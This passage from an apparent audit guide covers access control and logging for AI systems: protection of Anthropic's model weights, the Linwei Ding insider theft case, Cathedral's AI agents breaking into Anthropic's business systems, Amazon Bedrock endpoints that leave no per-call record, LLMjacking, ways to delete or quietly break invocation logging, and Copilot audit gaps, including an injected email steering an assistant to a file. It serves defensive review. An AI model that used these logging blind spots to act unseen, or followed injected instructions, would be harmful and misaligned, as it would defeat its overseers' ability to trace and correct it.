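ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, by which Anthropic means employees who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, who have no such access. The exclusion therefore applies to the people who appear in the weights column. Two-party authorization constrains them, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights. On this point ASL-3 seems to fall short of RAND's third level, which includes insiders. Anthropic planned stronger measures against sophisticated insiders.

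Outsiders can read these commitments and ask for evidence of the certifications that Anthropic lists, such as ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They can't see how many employees may request the weights, how often the second person refuses, what the bandwidth limit is, or how many exceptions there are. There must have been some exceptions in May 2025, because Anthropic planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses". Outside auditors examined an early version of the design and suggested important improvements, but the published account doesn't identify them. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the measures, so a reviewer should ask for the current version.

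### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, stole documents rather than model weights. His case is still useful because court papers describe in unusual detail how an insider's theft appeared in the company's records.

Ding was originally charged with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) raised the trade-secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files concerned the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During the same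 period, a Chinese startup offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded a company in China.

Google had restricted the files to employees whose work involved them, including Ding, who wrote software that helped the company's AI chips run efficiently. Google had authorized him to see confidential material about its data centers. A reviewer who compared his documented access with his configured access would have found nothing wrong with his permission to read the files.

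Google also had plenty of records. It logged file transfers, logins and badge scans, and both automated tools and human analysts regularly examined the data for signs of risk. The indictment gives these dates:

| Record | What it showed | When Google examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity history | Uploads to one personal account, May 2022 to May 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
| Network activity | Uploads to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while Ding was in China | By December 8, 2023 |
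| Camera footage at the building entrance | A colleague scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |

The network history had contained evidence of the theft for 19 months before Google found it. On December 8, Ding told a Google investigator that he had saved the newer files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. Google apparently did not search his earlier activity until three weeks later, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China.

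The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports, citing trial evidence, that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download came after the signed statement. If Google had searched his history on December 8, it could have found the older uploads before he made that extra copy.

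Log retention also mattered, because on December 29 the most recent of the older uploads was 241 days old. A company that kept transfer logs for only 90 days, the period RAND recommends for entry logs at computing facilities, would have had no record of those uploads.

A badge scan records which badge was used, but not who used it. Google's security team got an alert if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. The indictment does not mention whether Ding triggered this alert. Google learned who had scanned the badge from camera footage.

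At trial, the defense argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

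On September 1, the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500.

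In the matrix's terms, Ding's right to read the files was documented, configured and used. His employment agreement did not permit him to use them for anyone but Google, yet he could send them from the network to a personal account. Export was configured and used but not documented. A single entry for "access" would hide this gap, but a separate entry for export lets the reviewer test for it before anyone exploits it.

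Even a correct matrix that lists every right separately would not prevent all misuse, because some people need to read and export valuable material, and any of them may abuse that access. Anthropic's two main controls might not have stopped someone in Ding's position. He needed the documents for his job, so a colleague would probably have approved a request, and the files were far too small for a bandwidth limit to matter. The remaining control is to monitor how people use their legitimate rights, including how much they transfer and where they send it, soon enough to act.

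### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, not the Claude model. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached details of pay and job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

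Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the agents never reached the model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's responses.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was and how well Cathedral behaved. Cathedral tested under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which lets outside researchers look for and report flaws, and says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

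There is no public evidence that Cathedral came close to accessing the model weights, but the intrusion was a weak test of the controls that protect them. If Cathedral did keep its access to a minimum, its agents may never have tried to reach the weights from the systems they had entered. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are slightly better evidence of how well those controls work, but this evidence relies on Anthropic's account, and it is unclear whether the attempts involved any system that stores weights.

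Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. That leaves open how much the monitoring missed and how long the agents were inside before the first alert. A reviewer at Anthropic could settle this by checking the logs for when the agents first entered, when the first alert fired, when a person read it, and when the access ended.

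Business systems can affect the security of model weights even if they don't store any. An IT tool that can reset passwords or register new security keys might let an intruder pose as an employee who may request the weights, and then as the colleague who approves the request. The reviewer should find out which tools can change login credentials for the people in the weights column, and treat each one as a possible route to the weights.

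### Checking the weights column

The reviewer can begin by counting every subject that can read the weights, directly or indirectly. Suppose the folder's access control list has 12 researchers and three service accounts. Five administrators can add themselves to the list. Thirty engineers, including four of the 12 researchers, can log in to machines that run under one of the service accounts. The total is 12 + 3 + 5 + 30 − 4 = 46, about three times the 15 subjects on the list. If access requires two-party authorization, the reviewer should also count everyone who can approve a request or turn off the requirement.

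Next, the reviewer should inventory the stored copies of the weights, including those in backups, on the local disks of serving machines, and in checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Searching for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, will find identical copies under any name. It won't find a compressed or further-trained version, so the reviewer should also search for unusually large files. Some copies may be on other companies' machines. Anthropic says that partners who host its models must have equivalent controls, including audit logging and approval of access, and a reviewer should ask for evidence of these from each partner.

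The reviewer needs to know who can approve an export of model weights and whether that person can also carry it out. The approval should specify the model version, the destination and the date. If the approver sees only "transfer to partner", the requester could name a real partner and send the file somewhere else.

Finally, the reviewer checks the access records. These should identify the person or program, the copy, the machine and the time for each read, plus the destination and the number of bytes sent for each transfer. If the developer uses two-party authorization, the reviewer can match every human read to an approved request and check that it fell within the approved time window. With prior permission, the reviewer can also run two tests using dummy files. The first is to send a file as large as the weights to an outside address and see whether the bandwidth limit slows the transfer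 and sets off an alert. The second is to upload a few small documents to a personal cloud account, as Ding did, and note how many days pass before anyone asks about them.

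## Logging API calls to a hosted model: Amazon Bedrock

Most companies that use AI rent a model and never hold its weights. They are mainly concerned with the endpoint column of the matrix, meaning who may call the model and what record each call leaves. Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon's cloud division AWS, hosts models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A customer's programs use these models through API calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Bedrock is a useful case because a call can leave a full record, a partial one or none, depending on the settings and the address it is sent to.

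*Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a question on Amazon's support forum, describes two requests that a customer sent to the same OpenAI model at two different addresses. Both contained the words "Test logging", and the customer had switched on the log that stores the text of model calls. Only one request appeared in that log, although the bill showed usage from the other address. Amazon replied that the missing entry was expected.

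### Two addresses for the same models

Amazon calls the addresses `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, Amazon added the OpenAI-compatible service behind `bedrock-mantle` on December 3, 2025. Developers can move an existing OpenAI program to it by changing little more than the address and the key. The older address, `bedrock-runtime`, accepts Amazon's own request formats and now OpenAI's and Anthropic's as well. The models behind both addresses run on the same software and cost the same, so a developer choosing between them has little reason to think about logging.

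AWS used to recommend `bedrock-mantle` to newcomers, but since August 15, 2026 it has recommended `bedrock-runtime` for new applications. Existing programs don't have to move, so a company that followed the earlier advice may still send all its traffic to `bedrock-mantle`, which produces fewer records. The reviewer therefore has to find out which address each program uses.

The `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle` endpoints need separate columns in the access control matrix because they have separate permissions. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists `bedrock:InvokeModel` for the first and `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference` for the second. A policy that denies only `bedrock:InvokeModel` therefore leaves `bedrock-mantle` open, which is easy to overlook. The sample policy for blocking a model in AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a page about misuse of Bedrock last revised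 in May 2025, covers only the older permissions. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* also shows that Guardrails, Bedrock's own filters for prompts and answers, work only on `bedrock-runtime`.

### The three recorders

CloudTrail, the general audit log for AWS, sorts events into two classes. Management events are operations on the customer's resources, such as starting a fine-tuning job. CloudTrail records them by default, at no charge. Data events are operations within a resource, such as reading a stored file. They are often far more numerous, and CloudTrail records them only if the customer turns them on and pays extra. Bedrock's own model invocation logging, which is also off by default, can store the full text of prompts and responses.

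CloudTrail classifies model calls differently on the `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle` endpoints. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes the usual calls on `bedrock-runtime` as management events, while *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* describes calls on `bedrock-mantle` as data events. Invocation logging doesn't cover `bedrock-mantle`, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

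| | `bedrock-runtime` | `bedrock-mantle` |
|---|---|---|
| **CloudTrail management events** (on by default) | The usual model calls, without their text | Listing models, managing fine-tuning jobs and projects, but no model calls |
| **CloudTrail data events** (off by default) | Less common kinds of model call, Guardrails checks | Model calls, without their text; file uploads and deletions |
| **Invocation logging** (off by default) | Model calls, with the text sent and returned | Not available |

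With the default settings, CloudTrail records who called a model through `bedrock-runtime`, when, and which model it was, but a call through `bedrock-mantle` leaves no individual record. Calls through `bedrock-mantle` are counted only in the totals on the bill and in the usage metrics. Amazon introduced those metrics only in June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*, 2026). Since August, customers who label their users and roles can also break down `bedrock-mantle` costs by those labels. A reviewer can use these totals to see that a team's spending tripled on Tuesday, but not to trace a particular request to a particular key.

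If the customer switches on data events, CloudTrail records roughly the same details for `bedrock-mantle` as it does for `bedrock-runtime` by default. No setting adds the text, so the customer's own program has to save it. In its forum reply, Amazon suggested logging only details such as each call's token counts and response time in that program. Amazon also suggested setting alarms on CloudTrail, where calls to `bedrock-mantle` "should still appear", but did not mention that an alarm for model calls would never go off unless the customer first switched on data events.

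Some parts of an AI application need data events whichever address it uses. When a Bedrock agent runs or a program searches a Bedrock knowledge base (a retrieval index), CloudTrail treats the action as a data event. If the retailer used a knowledge base for its help articles, the default log would show the assistant's calls to the model on `bedrock-runtime` but not its searches. (Whether a record lists every file the assistant read is a further problem, which arose with Microsoft 365 Copilot.)

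Copying Amazon's instructions doesn't reliably close these gaps. AWS gives a command meant to log all Bedrock data events, but it includes only agents, knowledge bases, Guardrails and automated workflows called flows. The same page lists other types that need to be switched on, including stored prompts and agents defined within a single request.

As of 2025, neither Google's nor Microsoft's model platform logged individual model calls by default. Google Cloud always recorded administrative changes, but calls to models on Vertex AI fell under "data access" logs, which the customer had to turn on. Storing the text of those calls was a separate option. Microsoft's Azure recorded administrative changes automatically but logged model requests only after the customer created a diagnostic setting, and those logs left out the prompts and answers. `bedrock-runtime` therefore logs more by default than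 either platform, while `bedrock-mantle` is similar to them.

### Reading a record

AWS publishes a sample CloudTrail record for a call through `bedrock-mantle`. These are the most useful fields for a reviewer:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity` | User `userxyz` in account 111122223333 | The caller, which is the row of the matrix |
| `accessKeyId` | AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE | The public identifier of a key; the prefix AKIA marks a long-term key |
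| `bearerTokenType` | ABSK | The caller used a Bedrock API key; ABSK is the prefix of the long-term kind |
| `eventTime` | 2026-05-30T14:32:11Z | The time, in UTC |
| `eventName` | CreateInference | A model call |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.0 | The network address from which the request came |
| `model` | anthropic.claude-opus-4-7 | The model called |
| `metadata` | team: platform | A label that the caller supplied |
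| `requestID` | a1b2c3d4-5678-90ab-cdef-EXAMPLE22222 | A number that identifies this request |

The CloudTrail record covers most of what NIST asks for in AU-3. The outcome is less obvious because CloudTrail adds an error code only when a request fails, so a reviewer has to infer success from the absence of a code. The record does not contain the prompt, the answer, or the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

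For the retailer's assistant, the caller would be the serving account, not the customer who asked the question. The retailer's program could put a conversation number in `metadata` so the reviewer could match the call to the retailer's own records. But CloudTrail copies this field as the caller wrote it, so someone using a stolen key could enter any value. AWS also warns customers not to put passwords or other secrets in this field.

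Invocation logging supplies most of the missing information. In AWS's sample record, the caller is a role named MyRole, the request used 25 tokens and the response used 150. The record also has fields for the request ID and the full request and response. Bedrock fills in every field except `requestMetadata`, which again holds labels supplied by the caller. In May 2026, Amazon extended support for these labels to all four of Bedrock's native model calls, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026).

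Each record holds up to 100 KB of text for the request and 100 KB for the response. Each limit is about 100,000 characters of plain English, which a long conversation with several retrieved documents can exceed. Bedrock stores anything larger as a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage service and puts a reference in the record. A company that sends its records to CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's other destination for them, also has to name an S3 location for these large files. Anyone who exports the records without the separate files will lose the longest conversations. How long to keep the text and who may read it are partly legal questions.

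In a streaming call, the answer arrives piece by piece, so the number of tokens is unknown at the start. CloudTrail therefore writes one event for the request and another when the answer is complete. In AWS's sample, the second event lists 18,694 input tokens, 356 output tokens and the ID of the original request. If the customer also logs Bedrock data events, CloudTrail adds a copy of each event, so 1,000 streaming calls produce 4,000 events. To count each call once, the reviewer keeps only events with the type `AwsApiCall` and the category `Management`.

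A search filter can also hide model calls that CloudTrail logged. AWS warns that CloudTrail marks these calls as read-only, so a search limited to changes will miss them. But the sample record of an ordinary `bedrock-runtime` call has `readOnly` set to false, so it is safest to search without filtering on that field.

### Stolen keys

Security researchers call the theft of access to a hosted model "LLMjacking." The thief calls models with someone else's key or sells the access, and the account owner gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have lost hundreds of thousands this way.

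Intruders with stolen keys look for accounts where invocation logging is off. In one attack that Techzine covered, the intruder checked whether logging was on before calling any models. Accounts that nobody uses for AI are a particular risk because companies have little reason to set up logging in them. Since October 2025, every AWS account has had access to Bedrock's models by default, provided the caller has the right permissions. AWS notes that intruders seldom turn logging on.

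The account owner can still use CloudTrail to catch someone misusing a key. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* is a detection rule published by Elastic, a security software company. The rule is a ready-made search that raises an alert when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then call one. Elastic explains that programs in production almost always use temporary credentials, so this sequence deserves an investigation. The investigator identifies the key's owner, checks whether that person should be using Bedrock, and searches code and build logs for a leaked copy.

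The rule won't catch a thief who uses temporary credentials, and a legitimate developer who tries a new model with a long-term key may trigger it. On `bedrock-mantle`, the default settings record the listing but not the call that follows, so a rule that needs both can't match. AWS also warns that searches built for `bedrock-runtime` will miss `bedrock-mantle` events because the two have different source names.

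Reviewers can also look for requests to raise the account's limit on calls per minute, which intruders sometimes send to Amazon. CloudTrail records these requests under a different service, so a search limited to Bedrock won't find them.

### Changes to the log settings

One command can delete the invocation logging configuration for a whole Region, Amazon's term for a geographic group of data centers. Bedrock then stores no prompts or answers from calls there until someone restores the setting. A change to the log settings is therefore one of the most important events in the log, because it affects the evidence about everything that happens afterward rather than about a single call.

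CloudTrail records changes to the logging configuration as management events by default. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) raises a high-severity alert when someone deletes or overwrites the configuration. Overwriting it can send the records to an unmonitored destination while logging still appears to be on. Bedrock accepts only destinations in the same account and Region, so a reviewer who finds a changed destination should also be able to find the records, unless someone has deleted them.

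Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration*, a rule from another security software company, is narrower.

| | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted configuration | yes | yes |
| Overwritten configuration | yes | no |
| Failed attempts | no | yes |

Splunk's rule is off until the customer enables it. It then runs every hour and searches a period ending ten minutes earlier, so an alert can arrive up to about 70 minutes after the deletion. A reviewer who sees the rule in a company's catalogue should check that it is running and who receives the alerts.

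Both companies point out that administrators have good reasons to make these changes, such as moving the logs to a new destination. The reviewer can list every such change during the year and match each one to an approved request. CloudTrail's built-in history covers only the last 90 days, so a year-long review requires a trail, a setting that copies events to storage for longer.

Suppose the retailer's trail shows that an administrator deleted the configuration at 02:10 one night in March and restored it at 05:40. The text of conversations from those three and a half hours is missing. CloudTrail will still show which accounts called models through `bedrock-runtime`, so the reviewer can at least see whether the traffic was normal. `bedrock-mantle` has no such backup. If someone switches off data events there, individual calls are no longer recorded at all, and neither rule covers that change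 because it is made in CloudTrail's settings, not Bedrock's.

### Testing every route

Suppose the retailer uses Amazon as its provider and has a production account and a development account, each with permission to use Bedrock in Virginia and Oregon. With two addresses in each Region, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes to a model. The reviewer gets the list of accounts from the company's billing records, because the assistant's developers may know only about their own. The assistant uses only one route, `bedrock-runtime` in the production account in Virginia, but someone with a stolen key could try all eight.

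The reviewer first reads the settings for each account and Region to learn what records to expect. Each trail's settings list the data events it captures. The invocation logging page shows whether logging is on, where the records go, and which types of content they include. If a company selected only text, its invocation logs will not include images.

Then the reviewer sends a harmless request by each route, with a different marker in each, such as "audit test 5", and notes the time and request ID. Invocation logs include the text, so the marker can go in the prompt. CloudTrail omits the text, but for calls in OpenAI's formats on `bedrock-mantle` it usually records the `metadata` label, so the marker can go there. For calls in Anthropic's format, CloudTrail records only the model, whether the response was streamed, and the maximum response length, so the reviewer can use an unusual maximum,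 such as 137 tokens, as the marker.

The results might look like this:

| Account and Region | `bedrock-runtime` | `bedrock-mantle` |
|---|---|---|
| Production, Virginia | CloudTrail record and full text | No record |
| Production, Oregon | CloudTrail record only | No record |
| Development, Virginia | CloudTrail record only | CloudTrail record |
| Development, Oregon | CloudTrail record only | CloudTrail record |

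The retailer has a full record of its assistant's calls, and a reviewer who tested only the assistant would have found nothing wrong. But anyone with a suitable key for the production account could use `bedrock-mantle` without leaving an individual record. Somebody evidently switched on data events in the development account but not in production.

The simplest remedy is to remove access that nobody needs. If no program in production uses `bedrock-mantle` or Oregon, the retailer can deny both, and the reviewer can repeat the tests to confirm that Amazon refuses the requests. Switching on data events in production still makes sense, because they cost almost nothing when there are no calls to record and may reveal refused attempts.

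Whether a call is logged can depend on the request format as well as the address. AWS says that invocation logging on `bedrock-runtime` covers OpenAI's two formats, whereas the forum reply mentioned only Amazon's own. AWS doesn't mention Anthropic's format, which `bedrock-runtime` also accepts. If a program uses that format, the reviewer should send a test request in it. Amazon updates these pages often, so the review should include the date of each test.

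Logging can also fail while it is turned on. Bedrock counts successful and failed deliveries of invocation records, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*. The reviewer should ask about any failed deliveries during the year. Comparing successful deliveries with the number of calls is less useful, because Bedrock sends records to S3 in batches.

Finally, the reviewer checks who can stop or alter the records. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a copy of Elastic's rule with extra advice, recommends that only a few administrators be able to delete or overwrite the logging configuration. Someone can also stop delivery without touching that configuration by removing Bedrock's permission to write to the S3 bucket or, if the company encrypts the bucket with its own key, Bedrock's permission to use that key. Neither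 Elastic's rule nor Splunk's would raise an alert for this, though the count of failed deliveries should rise.

Bedrock's records must first go to the same account as the model calls, so that account's administrators may be able to delete them. To follow NIST's advice to keep logs on a separate system, the retailer has to copy the records to another account that those administrators can't access. The reviewer can test this by looking for one of the marked requests in the copy and then asking one of those administrators to try to delete it.

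## Recording what an assistant does for a user: Microsoft 365 Copilot

CloudTrail's record of a Bedrock call identifies the account that called the model. When an assistant opens company files, the reviewer also needs to know which employee asked and which files the assistant read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can use a user's emails and documents to answer questions. It relies on delegated access, which means it acts with that user's permissions.

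### The user, the assistant and the file

Suppose an employee, Priya, asks an assistant to summarize a contract, and the assistant opens the file. A useful record lists Priya, the assistant and the contract. If the log lists only Priya, she appears to have opened the contract herself. And if an attacker had hidden instructions in an email that led the assistant to the contract, Priya would be blamed for opening a file she never asked about. If the log lists only the assistant, a reviewer can't tell which employee made the request or who received the contents. If it lists only the file, the reviewer can't find the right row of the matrix.

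Two shortcuts produce such records. *AI Identity* (2026) describes agents that reuse the user's own token, a temporary digital pass, so other systems record only the user. Other agents use their own fixed key, so those systems record only the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both. In OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act for a person, the token's `sub` field can identify the user and its `act` field can identify the agent.

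Under Tallam's rule, an assistant's effective rights should not exceed the overlap of its own rights and the user's. Delegated permissions in Microsoft's cloud already work this way, according to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*. Microsoft gives the example of Tom, who uses an app with a permission called `Files.Read.All`. Despite the name, the app can read only the files that Tom can already open. The limit works in both directions, as two invented files show:

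| File | Tom's rights | The app's rights | The app's rights when working for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast | read, edit | read | read |
| Board minutes | none | read | none |

The overlap protects the forecast from a faulty app and the board minutes from Tom. It can also be narrower than a user expects. If a company encrypts a file with a Microsoft sensitivity label, Copilot can return the file's contents only to a user who has the right to both view and extract its text.

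The overlap doesn't help when the user's own rights are too broad. If somebody shared the salary file with the whole company years ago, Tom may never have noticed, but an assistant that searches everything he can open may find it. The reviewer should look for overshared files before the company switches on an assistant.

Some agents run with no user signed in, for instance overnight. Only the agent's own permissions then limit what it can access, so the reviewer has to examine its row in the access control matrix as strictly as a person's. In Agent 365, Microsoft treats an agent much like a user. The agent can read a file only after someone explicitly shares it, and the audit log covers the agent's interactions with people, tools and other agents.

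### What a Copilot record contains

Microsoft 365 creates an audit record automatically when someone uses Copilot, as long as the company has auditing on. The record shows who the user was and when and where the exchange took place. Microsoft lists these among the other fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `AppIdentity`, `AppHost` | The Copilot application, and the program in which the user opened it, such as Word |
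| `AgentId`, `AgentName`, `AgentVersion` | The agent, if one took part |
| `AccessedResources` | Each file, email or other item that Copilot used, with its name, location and sensitivity label, the action (such as read or modify) and whether it succeeded |
| `Messages` | Identification numbers for the prompt and the responses, and a flag for attempts to get around Copilot's safeguards |
| `AISystemPlugin` | Extensions in use; the value `BingWebSearch` shows that Copilot consulted the public web |
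| `ModelTransparencyDetails` | The model's name, version and publisher |

`AccessedResources` is the most useful field for comparing the log with the matrix, because it gives the column and the action. It also has a flag for files in which Microsoft detected hidden instructions to the assistant. In Priya's case, that flag would be a reason to doubt that she wanted the contract.

The record leaves out what people typed. `Messages` contains only numbers, so a reviewer can see that Priya asked something at 10:14 and that Copilot read the contract, but not what she asked. Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) confirms in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that audit logs include neither prompts nor responses. Another Microsoft page says that the audit log captures both, but it sends readers to activity explorer, a viewing tool, to see the text. That tool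 probably combines the audit record with text stored elsewhere. Only members of a special role group can see the text there. A reviewer who exports the log and finds no text shouldn't conclude that someone deleted it.

The text is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and a company can retrieve it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting legal evidence. The different records last for different periods:

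| Record | What it adds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit record | User, time and files | 180 days by default |
| Mailbox copy | Text of prompts and responses | Depends on the company's retention policy for Copilot |
| Audit records from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file stores | Other activity on the same files | One year for users with an E5 license, Microsoft's top tier, and 180 days for others |
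| Copilot memories | What Copilot has saved about a user | Until the user or an administrator deletes them |

These retention periods can leave a year-long review incomplete. If the reviewer arrives on December 1, Copilot records kept for the default period go back only to June 4, while those from the file stores may cover the whole year. Microsoft lets companies with the right licenses keep audit records for up to ten years. But the period is fixed when a record enters the system, so extending it applies only to new records.

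A keyword search of the mailbox copies returns only the messages that contain the word, so it may find Copilot's answer without the question. An optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after. Another collects the files that the messages refer to, but a file may have changed since Copilot read it. A company that needs the version Copilot read has to apply a retention label beforehand so that Microsoft 365 keeps it.

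### The 2025 defect

In 2025, some Copilot audit records did not name files that Copilot had used. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, reported this to Microsoft on July 4, and Microsoft released a full fix in mid-August.

Microsoft and Korman disagreed about whether to tell customers about the fault. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Microsoft rated it "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, saying that customers didn't need to install anything and that the fault was not "critical". On August 14 it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the fault. Korman objected that ordinary use could create gaps in the log by accident, and that some customers, such as those covered by the US health privacy law HIPAA, rely on the log to comply with the law.

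Korman has the stronger argument. Customers had nothing to install, but they did need to stop treating their older records as complete. Those records may also have been incomplete for longer than he first thought. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI startup, described faults in the logging of Copilot's file access at a security conference in August 2024, a year before the repair.

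Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an independent retest after the repair. The audit record now named the files that Copilot had reviewed. The mailbox copy also contained a list of those files, apparently a recent addition. This single published test is good evidence that Microsoft had fixed the reported fault, but weak evidence that no similar fault remained.

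Under the default settings, the last records from before the August 18, 2025 repair expired in February 2026. Companies that keep records for longer still have them. If one of these older records lists no file, that is poor evidence that Copilot read none.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows that repairs to a log don't always last. In August 2025, the researchers used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, to perform actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, then waited 24 hours for the records. Four kinds of event never appeared, including changes to how an agent checks its users' identity. All four appeared in October, after a repair, but two were missing again in November. By March 2026 those two were still appearing only some of the time, and Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A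 reviewer who tested only in October would have missed these gaps.

### Checking the log against a second source

Korman and Datadog could tell when a record was missing because they knew what they had done. A reviewer doesn't know what thousands of employees did last week, so to find missing records they have to compare the assistant's log with a second source, such as the file store's own log.

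Take the company assistant from the start, which answers employees' questions about company documents. The assistant's log and the file store's log should each have a record of every file it reads. The reviewer exports a week of both and matches the entries by user, file and time, allowing five seconds for differences between the clocks. The invented results are:

| | In the file store's log | Not in the file store's log |
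|---|---|---|
| **In the assistant's log** | 1,164 | 16 |
| **Not in the assistant's log** | 36 | unknown |

The assistant's log has 1,180 reads and the file store's has 1,200. The assistant's log lacks 36 (3%) of the file store's reads and has 16 that the file store's log lacks, which makes 52 mismatches. A reviewer who compared only the totals would see a difference of 20.

The reviewer next checks what the mismatches have in common. The 16 are files that the assistant had kept in memory and reused, so the file store had no new read to record. Of the 36 reads missing from the assistant's log, 31 came through its spreadsheet add-in. The log misses only 3% of reads overall, but it misses every read made through the add-in. The records of the other five reads, which are scattered across the week, may have been lost on the way to the log store.

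The unknown cell is for reads that neither log recorded. The assistant's log recorded 97% of the reads in the file store's log. If it also recorded 97% of the reads that the file store's log missed, which came to 16, then about half a read is missing from both logs. This estimate assumes that the logs miss reads independently, which may not be true here. If the add-in also reuses files from memory, those reads appear in neither log, and there could be any number of them.

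A reviewer needs a different second source to check Copilot's audit records. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log shows a `CopilotInteraction` event instead of the `FileAccessed` event logged when a person opens the file. Pistachio considers this correct because the user didn't open the file directly. But it means that comparing Copilot's records with `FileAccessed` events would produce almost no matches, even if both were complete. The file list in the mailbox copy is a better source, though a single fault at Microsoft could affect both the list and the audit record.

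Test actions avoid that weakness because the reviewer knows what each audit record should contain. The reviewer could put 40 dummy files in a test account, ask Copilot about each one from several of the programs that include it, and count how many audit records name the right file. Even 40 out of 40 would leave some doubt, because a fault that affected one read in 14 at random would have about a 5% chance of going undetected in all 40 tests.

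The comparison should also cover the copy of the log that the security team watches. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that a lapsed subscription can silently stop Copilot's audit records from reaching a company's monitoring tools. Microsoft's own log may still be complete when this happens.

### Agents that call other agents

An assistant that only reads files takes one step between the user and the file. An agent may take many, and it may hand part of the job to another agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the whole job a workflow ID, each step its own span ID, and each record the span ID of the step that caused it. If Priya asks her assistant to send a client last month's invoice, the records might look like this:

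| Workflow | Span | Parent span | Caller | Called | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W51 | 1 | | Priya | Assistant | Send the invoice |
| W51 | 2 | 1 | Assistant | Finance agent | Find the invoice |
| W51 | 3 | 2 | Finance agent | File store | Read the file |
| W51 | 4 | 1 | Assistant | Email tool | Send the message |

The reviewer follows the parent spans from the file read in span 3 back through spans 2 and 1 to Priya. If the finance agent fails to pass on the workflow and span IDs, the file store still has a valid record of an authorized agent reading a file, but nobody can tell which user the agent was acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "attribution gap" and describes such a call as more dangerous than one with no valid login, because it looks legitimate.

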